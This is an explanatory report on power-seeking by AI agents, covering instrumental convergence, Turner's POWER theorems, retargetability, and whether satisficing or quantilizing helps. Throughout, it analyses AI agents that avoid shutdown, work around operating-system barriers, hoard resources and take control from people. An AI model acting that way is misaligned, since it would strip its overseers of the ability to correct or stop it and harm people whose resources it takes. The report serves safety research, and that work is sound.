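# Whether power-seeking by advanced AI can be avoided through the structure of how an agent makes decisions

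## What is a decision procedure, and what counts as seeking power?

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Many arguments hold that a capable system will tend to seek power whatever its job, because staying switched on, holding resources and having many options help with nearly every job. The obvious remedy is to give the system goals that never require power people would object to it having. Other proposals leave the goals mostly unchanged and alter how the system uses them to make choices. Such a system might settle for a good enough result, copy what a trusted person would do, look only a short way ahead, or have no preference about when someone switches it off. Judging these proposals requires some decision theory, the mathematical study of choice.

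### From goals to choices

An agent is a system whose goals and beliefs guide what it does. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) gives a rough and slightly narrower definition, in which AI agents behave in whatever ways they believe will *best* achieve their goals. The word "best" assumes one way of deciding, and people who propose structural solutions mostly question that assumption.

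Suppose a household robot is sent to fetch milk. A state is everything about the world that matters to the errand at one moment: where the robot is, how much charge it has, and which shops have milk. An action is something the robot can do in a given state, such as walking to the corner shop. A policy specifies what the robot does in each situation it may meet, for instance "try the corner shop, and if it has no milk, go on to the supermarket". An outcome is what results, either a final state (milk in the fridge) or a whole history (milk in the fridge after two shops and forty minutes). An agent that values whole histories can care how it got the milk as well as whether it did.

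A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the agent values it. Say the robot's function gives 1 to milk from the corner shop after ten minutes, 0.8 to milk from the supermarket after thirty, 0.7 to milk from the supermarket after a wasted trip to the corner shop, and 0 to no milk. The corner shop has milk with probability 0.6 and the supermarket, independently, with probability 0.9. The expected utility of a policy π is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by their probabilities:

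EU(π) = Σ P(*o* | π) × u(*o*)

Going only to the corner shop scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Going only to the supermarket scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Trying the corner shop first and then, if necessary, the supermarket scores 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.85.

What the robot does also depends on its decision procedure, the rule that takes an agent from its options, beliefs and goals to a choice. Robots with the same utility function and the same beliefs about shops can have different decision procedures. A robot that maximises expected utility tries both shops. A satisficing robot, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, say 0.7, might do the same or might go straight to the supermarket. A robot that imitates its owner goes wherever the owner usually goes, without calculating expected utility.

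The standard assumption in this literature is that agents maximise expected utility. Tarsney adopts it but concedes that it is substantive. He treats it as an assumption about instrumental rationality, meaning skill in choosing means to ends. It does not limit what the agent values, since an agent can maximise expected utility under any ranking of outcomes.

### What a designer can change

The makers of the milk robot can alter what it values, how it turns values into choices, or what it is able to do. For example, they might count spilled milk as a bad outcome, have the robot accept any option above a threshold rather than seek the best one, or leave off the arms it would need to open the neighbour's fridge. Questions about the structure of decision-making concern how an agent turns values into choices.

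The distinction between values and procedure is blurry, so it would be a mistake to rely on it too heavily. Suppose the makers dislike the robot's habit of collecting spare batteries and impose a penalty of 0.1 for each one it takes. We can say either that the robot now disvalues batteries and maximises as before, or that it still values only milk but follows a new rule, "maximise milk minus a tenth per battery". Its behaviour is the same under both descriptions. Gaps in preferences raise the same difficulty. Suppose a robot ranks neither milk above bread nor bread above milk, and still ranks neither above the other when the milk is slightly fresher. That looks like a fact about its values. But a single utility function cannot represent such a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or in some order, so the robot also needs a new rule for choosing between options it does not rank.

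As a rough test, a feature is structural for this report's purposes if it survives when the makers change the goal from milk to paperclips or chess. A threshold passes, and so do the battery penalty and the gap if the makers can attach them to any errand. A love of human welfare fails because it is the goal. The test sorts designs by what their makers have to get right, though a philosopher might classify them differently.

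### Instrumental convergence

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) is a standard early statement of the worry that a harmless goal might lead to harmful conduct. Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example, used in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, is a robot built to play chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, which is a very poor outcome given its goal, so it will act to prevent that. It will also try to get space, time, energy and matter, because they would help it play, and it has no built-in concern for whoever has them now. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

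The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. As stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), the thesis is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Power is not on the list by name, but Tarsney suggests that many if not all of these items are forms of power or ways to get it.

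Bostrom's sentence moves from the claim that power would help with many goals to the claim that agents will pursue it, and later critics have distinguished the two. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take, even setting aside the chance of failure. He also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing technology would be irrational for that agent because it would only delay the milk. Bostrom had allowed for some of this, writing that agents without easy means of expansion, or with rivals of similar strength, may often find more resources not worth the effort of acquiring them. So the dispute is largely over how common the exceptions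 are, and how far they persist as agents become more capable and can gain power with less sacrifice. Gallow is also wary of assuming that the sacrifice shrinks with capability, since what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same division and adds a third, much stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Arguments for catastrophe need the third claim, and Thorstad thinks the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish it.

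Gallow's agent forgoes power because getting it would mean giving up too much, and Thorstad's because it has other values. A third way to accept that power is useful but deny that the agent will pursue it is to change how the agent decides. Thorstad notes in passing that many arguments for expecting AI agents to pursue power because it is useful assume that these agents optimise their goals, often by something like maximising expected utility. He sets the point aside, but all arguments for structural remedies start from it. In the same world, extra money would help a satisficing or imitating robot as much as a maximising one, but whether the robot tries to get it depends on how it decides.

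### Four things that go by the name of power-seeking

Tarsney describes power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Turner and colleagues define a closely related quantity, POWER, which averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals. Several kinds of behaviour fit Tarsney's description, and they do not always occur together.

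*Avoiding shutdown* covers disabling an off switch, hiding from the person who would press it, talking that person out of it, or leaving copies elsewhere. Tarsney explains its appeal by the options that survival keeps open. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so only one distribution over outcomes is available to it. With some idealisation, a surviving agent could get that same distribution by doing nothing, and it could usually get many others too. How to design a useful agent that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown is now a research topic in its own right, known as the shutdown problem.

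*Keeping options open* is milder, and includes what the robot does when it walks past both shops and what anyone does when they put off signing a lease. Gallow studied agents with randomly selected desires and found that instrumental rationality biases them towards choices that leave more choices for later. He found no such general bias towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement. He insists that preferring open options is different from preferring power in any ordinary sense, though the two can coincide in a particular decision.

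*Gathering resources* means acquiring money, energy, computing capacity, materials and, on a broad reading, information. It can be harmless, as when a robot charges its battery overnight. It becomes alarming when the amounts are large or the resources belong to someone else. Bostrom thought the amounts could be very large, because cheap, mature technology could turn basic matter and energy to almost any purpose.

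The catastrophic arguments are about *taking control from people*, where people lose the ability to decide things that were theirs to decide. Evidence for the other three kinds is not automatically evidence for this one. Thorstad argues, against formal results on shutdown, that an agent that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals has not yet disempowered anyone, since its goal might be to benefit humanity or to save the whales. Gallow remarks that if power is the means to one's own particular ends, there is no reason to assume that more power for the AI means less for us.

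The kinds of power-seeking are logically distinct, but they overlap in practice. People who cannot switch a machine off have lost some control over it, even if its only goal is to finish an errand. Resources are often scarce, and their owners often object when a machine takes them.

An agent can seek one kind of power without seeking the others, so a design may prevent one kind and leave the rest. An agent with no preference about when it is shut down might still accumulate money for as long as it runs. A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from hiding its off switch. And an agent could respect every decision humans make while arranging things so that they have fewer and fewer to make. To evaluate a claim that a design "prevents power-seeking", one therefore needs to know which kind it prevents.

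### Why look to structure at all?

Limiting what the agent can do is the most direct of the three approaches, but Omohundro doubted it would work in the long term. Using self-modification as his example, he argued that an intelligent system will try to work around an operating-system barrier if rewriting its own code would serve its goals. He was no more hopeful about giving the system an aversion to changing itself, since it might build a second system to do the work instead. The same concern applies to any restrictive decision procedure that the agent has reason to rewrite.

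Getting an AI's values right is difficult because there is so much to get right. Bostrom observed that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a particular island, than one with human-like values. He was writing about goals, but the point extends by analogy to decision procedures. A rule such as "accept anything above this threshold" or "do not prefer a longer life to a shorter one" takes one line to state, while nobody has written down human values even in a book. Such a rule may be easier to instil and to check for, and it might hold even if the agent's goals have come out slightly wrong. The analogy has limits, however, because a rule that is short in English can still be hard to train into a system and harder to verify once there.

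The premise that values are hard to instil is also disputed. Thorstad tried a well-known worst-case scenario on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that such systems do not need to be given goals in the crude, literal form that the old examples assume. This is a fair point against those examples, but an answer in conversation shows that a model can produce the right view, which is weaker evidence about what it would do several days into a task with something to gain. Tarsney finds it unclear whether reliably removing unwanted default tendencies will be hard.

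Constraining how an agent makes decisions also limits its usefulness. The satisficing robot may take the slower trip for no reason, and the imitating robot can do no better than its owner's habits. A robot that never leaves its cupboard doesn't seek power, but it doesn't fetch the milk either, so anyone proposing a design has to show that it restrains the agent and still leaves it useful.

Still, there is reason to think that the procedure matters even when the goal looks modest. Bostrom considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has the final goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be quite certain that they meet the specification, so it keeps checking and acquires more resources for further tests. Suppose it is 99.9% sure of success and one more test would raise that to 99.99%. The gain is less than a thousandth of the goal's full value, but a maximiser runs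 the test if doing so sacrifices nothing else it cares about and no other action scores higher. Bostrom concludes that such an agent could pursue resources without limit. An agent with the same goal that accepts anything above 99% has no reason to continue, though its rule doesn't forbid it from doing so.

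## Why do agents that maximise over outcomes tend to seek power?

Bostrom's paperclip maker has only one goal, but a claim that maximisers in general tend to seek power has to cover a great many goals, including ones nobody has thought of yet. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) did this by fixing a small world, varying the goal, and asking which actions would be best for most goals. They call the result the first formal theory of the statistical tendencies of optimal policies, and Thorstad notes that most later theorems on power-seeking build on their model.

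### A fixed world and a variable goal

The model is a finite Markov decision process (MDP), which is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A finite MDP has a finite number of states and actions. At each step the agent sees which state it is in and picks an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number each time it visits the state.

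For example, a robot might stand in a hall with two one-way passages. The left passage leads only to the garage. The right passage leads to a point from which the robot can enter either the kitchen or the study. Once the robot enters a room, it stays there.

The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. With γ = 0.5, each step of delay halves a reward's value, so a reward of 1 three steps away is worth 0.125 now. With γ = 0.99, the same reward is worth about 0.97.

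To compare policies, Turner and colleagues record how often the agent would visit each state under each policy, discounting later visits in the same way. They call this record a visit distribution. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the robot's policy is to go right and enter the kitchen. Its visit to the hall has a weight of 1, its visit to the right passage has a weight of 0.5, and its visits to the kitchen have weights of 0.25, 0.125 and so on for ever, which add up to 0.5. The value of the policy is therefore R(hall) + 0.5 × R(right passage) + 0.5 × R(kitchen). An optimal policy is one with the highest value. Choosing a policy amounts to choosing a visit distribution, and the agent's options at a state are the visit distributions it can bring about from there.

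### POWER

Turner and colleagues measure power by averaging, over many reward functions, how well an optimal agent could do from a given state *s*:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V∗(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R is a reward function picked at random from some distribution, and E is the average over that distribution. V∗(*s*, γ) is the optimal value, the largest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R could expect when starting in *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and cannot change that. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. Without that factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

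Suppose that *k* rooms are each one step away, that the robot must enter one of them and stay, and that each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot enters the room with the highest reward, M, and collects M at every step from then on. So V∗(*s*, γ) = R(*s*) + γM + γ²M + …, which equals R(*s*) + γM/(1 − γ), and the formula reduces to

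POWER(*s*, γ) = E[M] = *k*/(*k* + 1)

The last step holds because *k* random points cut the stretch from 0 to 1 into *k* + 1 gaps of equal average length, and *k* of those gaps lie below the highest point. POWER is 1/2 with one room available, 2/3 with two, 3/4 with three, and 0.99 with ninety-nine, so each extra room adds less than the one before.

An option adds less to an agent's POWER if the agent can't stay there. Turner and colleagues also consider an agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second spot, from which it must return on the next step. It can collect the second spot's reward only every other step, and its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9.

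One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. In the hall, going right seeks more POWER than going left, because the right passage has a POWER of 2/3 and the left passage has a POWER of 1/2.

### Counting goals

Those figures depend on the assumption that rewards are independent and uniform. If we were certain that only the garage carried any reward, no state would have more POWER than the garage. A theorem that held only for one convenient distribution would not be very interesting, so Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by counting variants of a goal.

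A reward function's orbit is the set of all variants produced by reassigning its numbers among the states. If the garage has a reward of 0.9, the kitchen 0.5, the study 0.2, and everything else 0, going left is optimal. But of the six ways to assign these three numbers to the three rooms, only two put the highest number in the garage. The other four make going right optimal.

The full orbit also moves rewards into the hall and the passages. It has 120 members, but they need not all be checked. Swapping the garage's reward with the kitchen's, and the left passage's with the right passage's, turns any variant where going left is strictly better into one where going right is strictly better. Repeating the swap undoes it, so no two variants turn into the same one. Going right is therefore strictly better in at least as many variants as going left. In this orbit it is better in more of them, because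 some variants (such as those with the 0.9 in the study) make right optimal both before and after the swap.

The exchange works because one of the two options on the right is a relabelled copy of the only option on the left. Renaming the left passage as the right passage and the garage as the kitchen turns one into the other.

Here, one quantity is larger than another for "most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many variants make it larger as make it smaller. The definition allows ties. For example, a reward function that gives every state the same number is the only member of its orbit, and under it the robot has no reason to go either way. The same method works for distributions over reward functions, so it applies whether the designers are unsure of the agent's goal or know it exactly.

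### The two main theorems

The first theorem shows that if the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the state with the larger set has at least as much POWER for most goals, whatever the discount rate. The copy can leave out options that are never uniquely best, such as pacing for ever between two rooms when the agent could stay in the better one.

The second theorem compares two actions, *a* and *b*. Suppose the options that follow *a* contain a copy of the options that follow *b*. If the agent cannot return to its starting point after *b*, then *a* tends to seek more POWER. If *a* and *b* are also the agent's only ways into the states beyond them, *a* tends to be optimal. The hall meets both conditions, so going right seeks POWER and is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues sum this up as a tendency to keep options open. This tendency can be benign.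 In one of their examples, a robot crosses a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase at once would strictly reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies tend not to break it.

A maximiser does not necessarily head for the state with the most POWER, because that state can be too far out of the way. Turner, the lead author, had suggested that an early version of the results showed nearly the opposite, until Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the mistake. His correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, uses the example of someone choosing between college, which leads to either of two careers, and trade school, which leads to a third career but leaves college open for later. Trade school gives more POWER because all three careers remain available. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is the best route two times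 out of three. In a small environment of this kind, Turner and colleagues calculate that the detour leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 rather than 2/3, but is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

### Why shutdown usually loses

Suppose the hall also has a button that switches the robot off immediately and permanently. The model treats being off as a terminal state, meaning one that leads only to itself. The exchange argument now fails at some discount rates, because the robot reaches the off state in one step and any room in two. If being off has a reward of 0.6, the kitchen 0.9 and everything else 0, then at γ = 0.5 switching off is worth 0.6 and walking to the kitchen 0.45, so an optimal robot presses the button. At γ = 0.9 the figures are 5.4 and 7.29, so it walks to the kitchen.

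For this reason the paper's result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step in the long run, which is the limiting case as γ approaches 1. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on the rewards it gets along the way. The robot can end up off, in the garage, in the kitchen or in the study. If all the rewards differ, being off has the highest reward in a quarter of the reassignments. With a thousand rooms, it would have the highest reward in one reassignment out of 1,001.

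More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent of this kind avoids ending up in any particular resting place if it could reach another. This applies equally to a spot in the middle of the floor and to the off state. A robot can pass through the middle of the floor on its way somewhere else, but because it cannot leave the off state, it has to avoid entering it. The paper applies the result to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement and ignoring the score. Touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run patterns within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them do not resemble the real score.

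The 2021 paper left open whether a bigger difference in options makes the tendency stronger. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis (2022), gives lower bounds on the strength of the tendency and concludes that it does grow, with a greater proportion of goals leading to power-seeking as more power is at stake.

These results cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They don't establish that maximisers will gather resources at other agents' expense, which Turner and colleagues conjecture for agents with γ close to 1. Turner and colleagues also give no formal account of whether an agent that seeks POWER tends to leave others with less of it, so the results don't establish that such an agent would take control from people.

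### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, which real systems rarely do in complicated settings. POWER involves the same idealisation, which can produce odd results. Some policy has you picking the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring a limited agent's power by the best policy it knows about. In their example, an agent with five possible end states starts out knowing nothing about its world and acts at random. With uniformly distributed rewards, its power by this measure is 1/2 at the start, 3/4 once it can find three of the end states, and 5/6 once it can find all five. The theorems themselves are about agents that have nothing left to learn. Turner and Tadepalli later argued that a wide range of non-maximising decision procedures also tend to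 produce power-seeking.

The environment is finite, and the agent knows how the environment works and always sees which state it is in. In most real tasks, the agent can see only part of the state.

The environment also needs certain symmetries, because one set of options has to contain an exact copy of another. Turner and colleagues concede that the symmetry requirements of the two main theorems are hard to satisfy. The long-run result requires less, and they expect it to apply to many structured environments, because these tend to contain repeated parts. For example, a robot that can move among three similar rooms has three similar sets of places to end up. However, irregular randomness can prevent an exact match, and they leave sets that are only almost similar to future work.

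"Most" here means most of the variants in an orbit, counted equally, whether or not anyone would ever build an agent with that goal. The paper acknowledges that designers do not choose reward functions blindly, but adds that it may still be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about how a given agent will behave by counting variants.

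The remaining assumption, that rewards attach to states, needs more explanation because changing it can either strengthen the tendency or remove it altogether.

### Goals about results and goals about actions

The robot has two buttons, A and B, and makes three presses. If it presses A first, it switches off and the later presses do nothing. If it presses B first, it stays on, and after that A moves it to the kitchen and B moves it to the study. Its goal might depend on where it ends up, on the sequence of places it has been, or on the sequence of buttons it has pressed. The table shows how many outcomes each kind of goal can distinguish. The last column assumes that no two outcomes have the same value.

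| What the goal depends on | Outcomes after switching off | Outcomes after staying on | Share of reassignments in which switching off is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final place | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Sequence of places | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| Sequence of presses | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

Once the robot is off, its presses no longer affect the world. If the goal depends on places, all the sequences of presses after that point count as one outcome, which has only one chance of receiving the highest value. If the goal depends on presses, the sequences remain distinct, and there are as many after A as after B. Swapping the values of the two groups turns every goal that favours A into one that favours B, and vice versa, so equal numbers of goals favour each. The same is true if the goal depends on both presses and places, because in this world the presses determine the places.

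So a goal about whole histories weakens the tendency to seek power only if the histories include actions, and strengthens it if they record only places. A sum of rewards on states cannot give each history any value one chooses, and for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, only the final place matters. The tie also depends on counting the robot's presses after it is switched off. If the record stops at shutdown, there is one history after A and four after B, and the share falls back to 1/5.

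Arbitrary goals about button presses are not a practical way to avoid power-seeking, because they do not describe any task. An agent that maximised one would seem to an onlooker to be pressing buttons at random. To make the robot useful, its makers might give a high value to every sequence of presses that gets milk into the fridge. They would then be grouping sequences by their results again, and a robot that switched itself off on the first press would rule out nearly all of the high-value sequences.

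### An earlier result about resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resource gathering directly. It divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a utility function that adds up the values of the regions' final states. Resources from one region make new actions possible in others. Every optimal strategy exploits a region if the agent is indifferent to it, can extract resources from it without permanently using any up, and could achieve more elsewhere with those resources than without them. If the agent does value the region somewhat, this still holds as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. The proof does not rely on counting how many goals favour seeking power, so it applies to a single known agent, but it assumes that the resources are useful and take little to extract.

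In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy example, each region is a string of bits, and the agent can burn a bit for the energy to change another from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent wants 1s everywhere except in one region, which it is indifferent to. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of that region's bits. If it values 1s in that region too, it sets the bits there to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. People who lived there and had other plans for the region would lose out in both cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid this. The agent's makers can give it the right goals for the regions where people live, or they can avoid building a powerful agent that maximises a utility function, even approximately.

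## Does it help if the agent does not maximise?

The theorems about POWER concern agents that always follow a best policy, so maximising might be what causes power-seeking. If so, satisficing would be an obvious remedy, since it gives Bostrom's paperclip maker no reason to keep testing. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a satisficer as behaving differently once it reaches the range of outcomes it finds acceptable.

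*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) argues that satisficing does not remove the tendency to keep options open. In the authors' view, the earlier results depended on retargetability, not on maximising. An agent is retargetable if changing its goal can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Satisficers have this property, and so do many other agents.

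### Why retargetability is enough

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. The agent's utility function assigns 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in some order, so there are six possible utility functions.

Suppose the agent maximises and its makers have assigned the 10 to death, so it goes left. If they swap the numbers for death and the cherry, it goes right to get the cherry. If they instead swap the numbers for death and the apple, it goes right to get the apple. The two swaps turn one goal that leads to death into two that lead to survival.

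More generally, let A and B be two sets of outcomes (here, death and the two fruits). The decision procedure has a parameter, such as a utility function, whose values the agent's makers can rearrange. The procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single rearrangement turns every setting of the parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. It is *n-fold retargetable* if *n* different rearrangements each do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, even from different starting settings. The rearranged settings must also be ones the agent could have, which matters if its makers have ruled out some goals in advance.

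If a procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A. The proof is a counting argument. Suppose *m* settings in an orbit favour A. Applying one rearrangement to them gives *m* settings that favour B, which are all different because a rearrangement can be undone. Each further rearrangement gives *m* more that the earlier ones did not produce. After *n* rearrangements there are *nm* settings that favour B, and there may be others that this method does not reach. In the Pac-Man example, two goals make a maximiser die. Swapping death with the cherry turns them into two goals that make it survive, and swapping death with the apple gives two more.

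This proof does not rely on maximising, or even on utility. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent whose parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. The agent dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 for any of the other five numbers saves it, so the procedure is five-fold retargetable from death to survival, although the agent has no goal in any ordinary sense.

### Four ways of choosing an ending

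The table shows the probability that Pac-Man survives under each of the six goals, for four decision procedures. The maximiser picks the ending with the highest utility and the minimiser picks the one with the lowest. The Boltzmann chooser, a common model of imperfect rationality, picks each ending with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility, so it usually picks the best ending but occasionally a worse one. The satisficer picks at random, with equal probabilities, from the endings with a utility of at least 3.

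| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | >0.999 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | >0.999 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann chooser each favour survival under four goals and death under two. This holds even for the minimiser because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative, and there are still two fruits and only one death.

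The satisficer, by contrast, favours survival under only two of the six goals, the ones that give death a utility of 0. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable, so the satisficer is equally likely to die or survive. Turner and Tadepalli say that two-thirds of the goals strictly favour survival under all four procedures, but by their own figures only one-third do for the satisficer. The theorem still holds, because it compares the number of goals that favour survival with the number that favour death, and no goal makes the satisficer favour death.

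### Rules that depend only on expected utility

Turner and Tadepalli prove the same result for a list of procedures:

- choosing an option with the highest expected utility, including the variant that breaks ties at random;
- choosing an option with the lowest expected utility;
- Boltzmann choice;
- drawing some number of options at random and taking the best of them;
- satisficing, in the form used in the table;
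- quantilizing, which means picking at random from the best fraction *q* of options, when the base distribution makes every option equally likely.

In the Pac-Man example, a quantilizer of this kind with *q* = 2/3 picks at random from the best two endings, so it behaves exactly like the satisficer. Proposals for quantilizers usually start from a base distribution that favours ordinary behaviour, and this result does not cover those cases. The proposals also come with a separate bound on the harm the agent can do.

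A more general theorem covers every procedure in which the probability of choosing an option depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. It even covers an agent that chooses the option whose expected utility is closest to 7, or one that tosses a coin to decide whether to maximise or satisfice. If B contains *n* copies of A, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many utility functions make such a procedure favour B as make it favour A.

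This is because such a rule depends only on the options' utilities, not on what the options are. Suppose a utility function makes the agent die with probability 0.8, get the cherry with probability 0.15 and get the apple with probability 0.05. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry also swaps their probabilities, so the agent gets the cherry with probability 0.8 and dies with probability 0.15. So for every utility function that makes death more likely than survival, this swap gives one that makes survival more likely, and swapping the utilities of death and the apple gives another.

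This argument depends on the copies, and having more options is not enough. Suppose that on the right Pac-Man can no longer pick his fruit, but only choose between a gamble with a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and one with these chances reversed. There are still two options on the right and one on the left, but neither gamble is a copy of certain death. Let the three utilities be 10, 9 and 0. If death has the 10, a maximiser goes left. If death has the 9, the better gamble is worth only 7, so it goes left again. It goes right only if death has the 0, which happens in two of the six arrangements, so the tendency is reversed in this orbit.

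Tarsney has this kind of condition in mind when he says that the power-seeking theorems, including this one, make substantial assumptions about the decisions agents face. But Turner and Tadepalli need fewer assumptions than the 2021 paper did. They do not require an optimal policy, and the counting theorem does not assume a finite environment, though they say they do not see how to apply it to environments with infinitely many states that the agent only partly observes.

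The sets A and B could also be about money. The same argument applies if the outcomes that require a large budget contain many copies of the outcomes that don't require one. But someone would have to show that they do, and the worked examples are about staying alive and reaching more of the environment. Accordingly, Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, counts Turner and Tadepalli's paper among the results that concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown but do not show that agents will pursue power itself.

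### What the average hides

Every procedure in the table has the same average, 2/3, because survival covers two of the three endings and each ending has an average probability of 1/3. Under each utility function, the probabilities of the three endings add up to 1. Across the whole orbit, each ending has each value equally often, so a rule that depends only on expected utility gives all three endings the same average probability. An agent that ignores its utility function and picks an ending at random also survives with probability 2/3.

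The random chooser survives more often than not because more endings involve surviving, so it would be odd to say that it wants to live. The theorem describes a tendency across goals, not a drive within any one agent. Thorstad calls facts about permuted goals "motivationally inert", since an agent acts on the values it has and not on rearrangements of them. The theorem is more useful to someone who does not know what goal an agent will end up with and thinks the permuted versions are about equally likely.

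The random chooser can still reach whichever ending it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man that moves at random may well run into the ghost, but one that picks a random ending and navigates to it competently must usually stay alive on the way. So an agent can have the tendency without optimising its choice of outcome, as long as it is good at bringing about the outcome it has chosen.

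### Does satisficing help at all?

The averages are the same, but satisficing changes what happens under particular goals. If death, which represents shutdown here, has a utility of 5, the maximiser never dies and the satisficer dies half the time. If death has a utility of 10, the maximiser always dies and the satisficer still dies half the time. Satisficing therefore makes an agent more willing to shut down when shutdown is acceptable but not best, and less willing when shutdown is best. Designers who managed to give an agent a goal that ranked shutdown first would be better off if it maximised.

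The improvement in the middle case shrinks as the number of acceptable outcomes grows. The earlier robot, with an off switch and a thousand rooms, has 1,001 possible outcomes. If these all have different utilities and the robot's threshold accepts the best 500, being off is acceptable in about half of the reassignments, but even then the robot picks it with a probability of only 1/500. A maximiser would be certain to switch off in one reassignment out of 1,001. The satisficer's average probability of switching off is also 1/1,001, but it is unlikely to switch off in any reassignment.

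This version of satisficing can also cause trouble when the goal is known and harmless. Suppose the milk robot accepts any outcome in which there is milk in the fridge. In one such outcome it buys the milk and stops. In nine others it buys the milk and then uses its owner's bank card for something else, which doesn't affect its utility. If it picks at random from the ten, there is a 90% chance that it will misuse the card. A maximiser that breaks ties at random would be just as likely to do so. The threshold removes the robot's reason to prefer outcomes that require more power, but doesn't give it a reason to avoid them.

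Most of this depends on the equal probabilities. A satisficer could instead consider its options in a fixed order and take the first acceptable one. If Pac-Man considers death first, he dies under the four goals that give death a utility of 5 or 10 and survives under the other two. This reverses the tendency. The theorem does not apply because this rule treats two options with the same expected utility differently. A milk robot that considered "buy the milk and stop" first would leave the bank card alone.

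*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* uses a learning rule that subtracts the satisfaction level from an action's value and multiplies the result by the share of past trials in which the agent took that action. When every action falls short, the product is least negative for actions the agent has rarely tried, so it explores. Once a familiar action exceeds the level, the agent tends to stay with it. Simon's description is arguably closer to this kind of agent than to one that chooses at random from all acceptable actions. Because the agent's choice depends on its history as well as on the value of each option, whether this makes it safer depends on what it has done so far.

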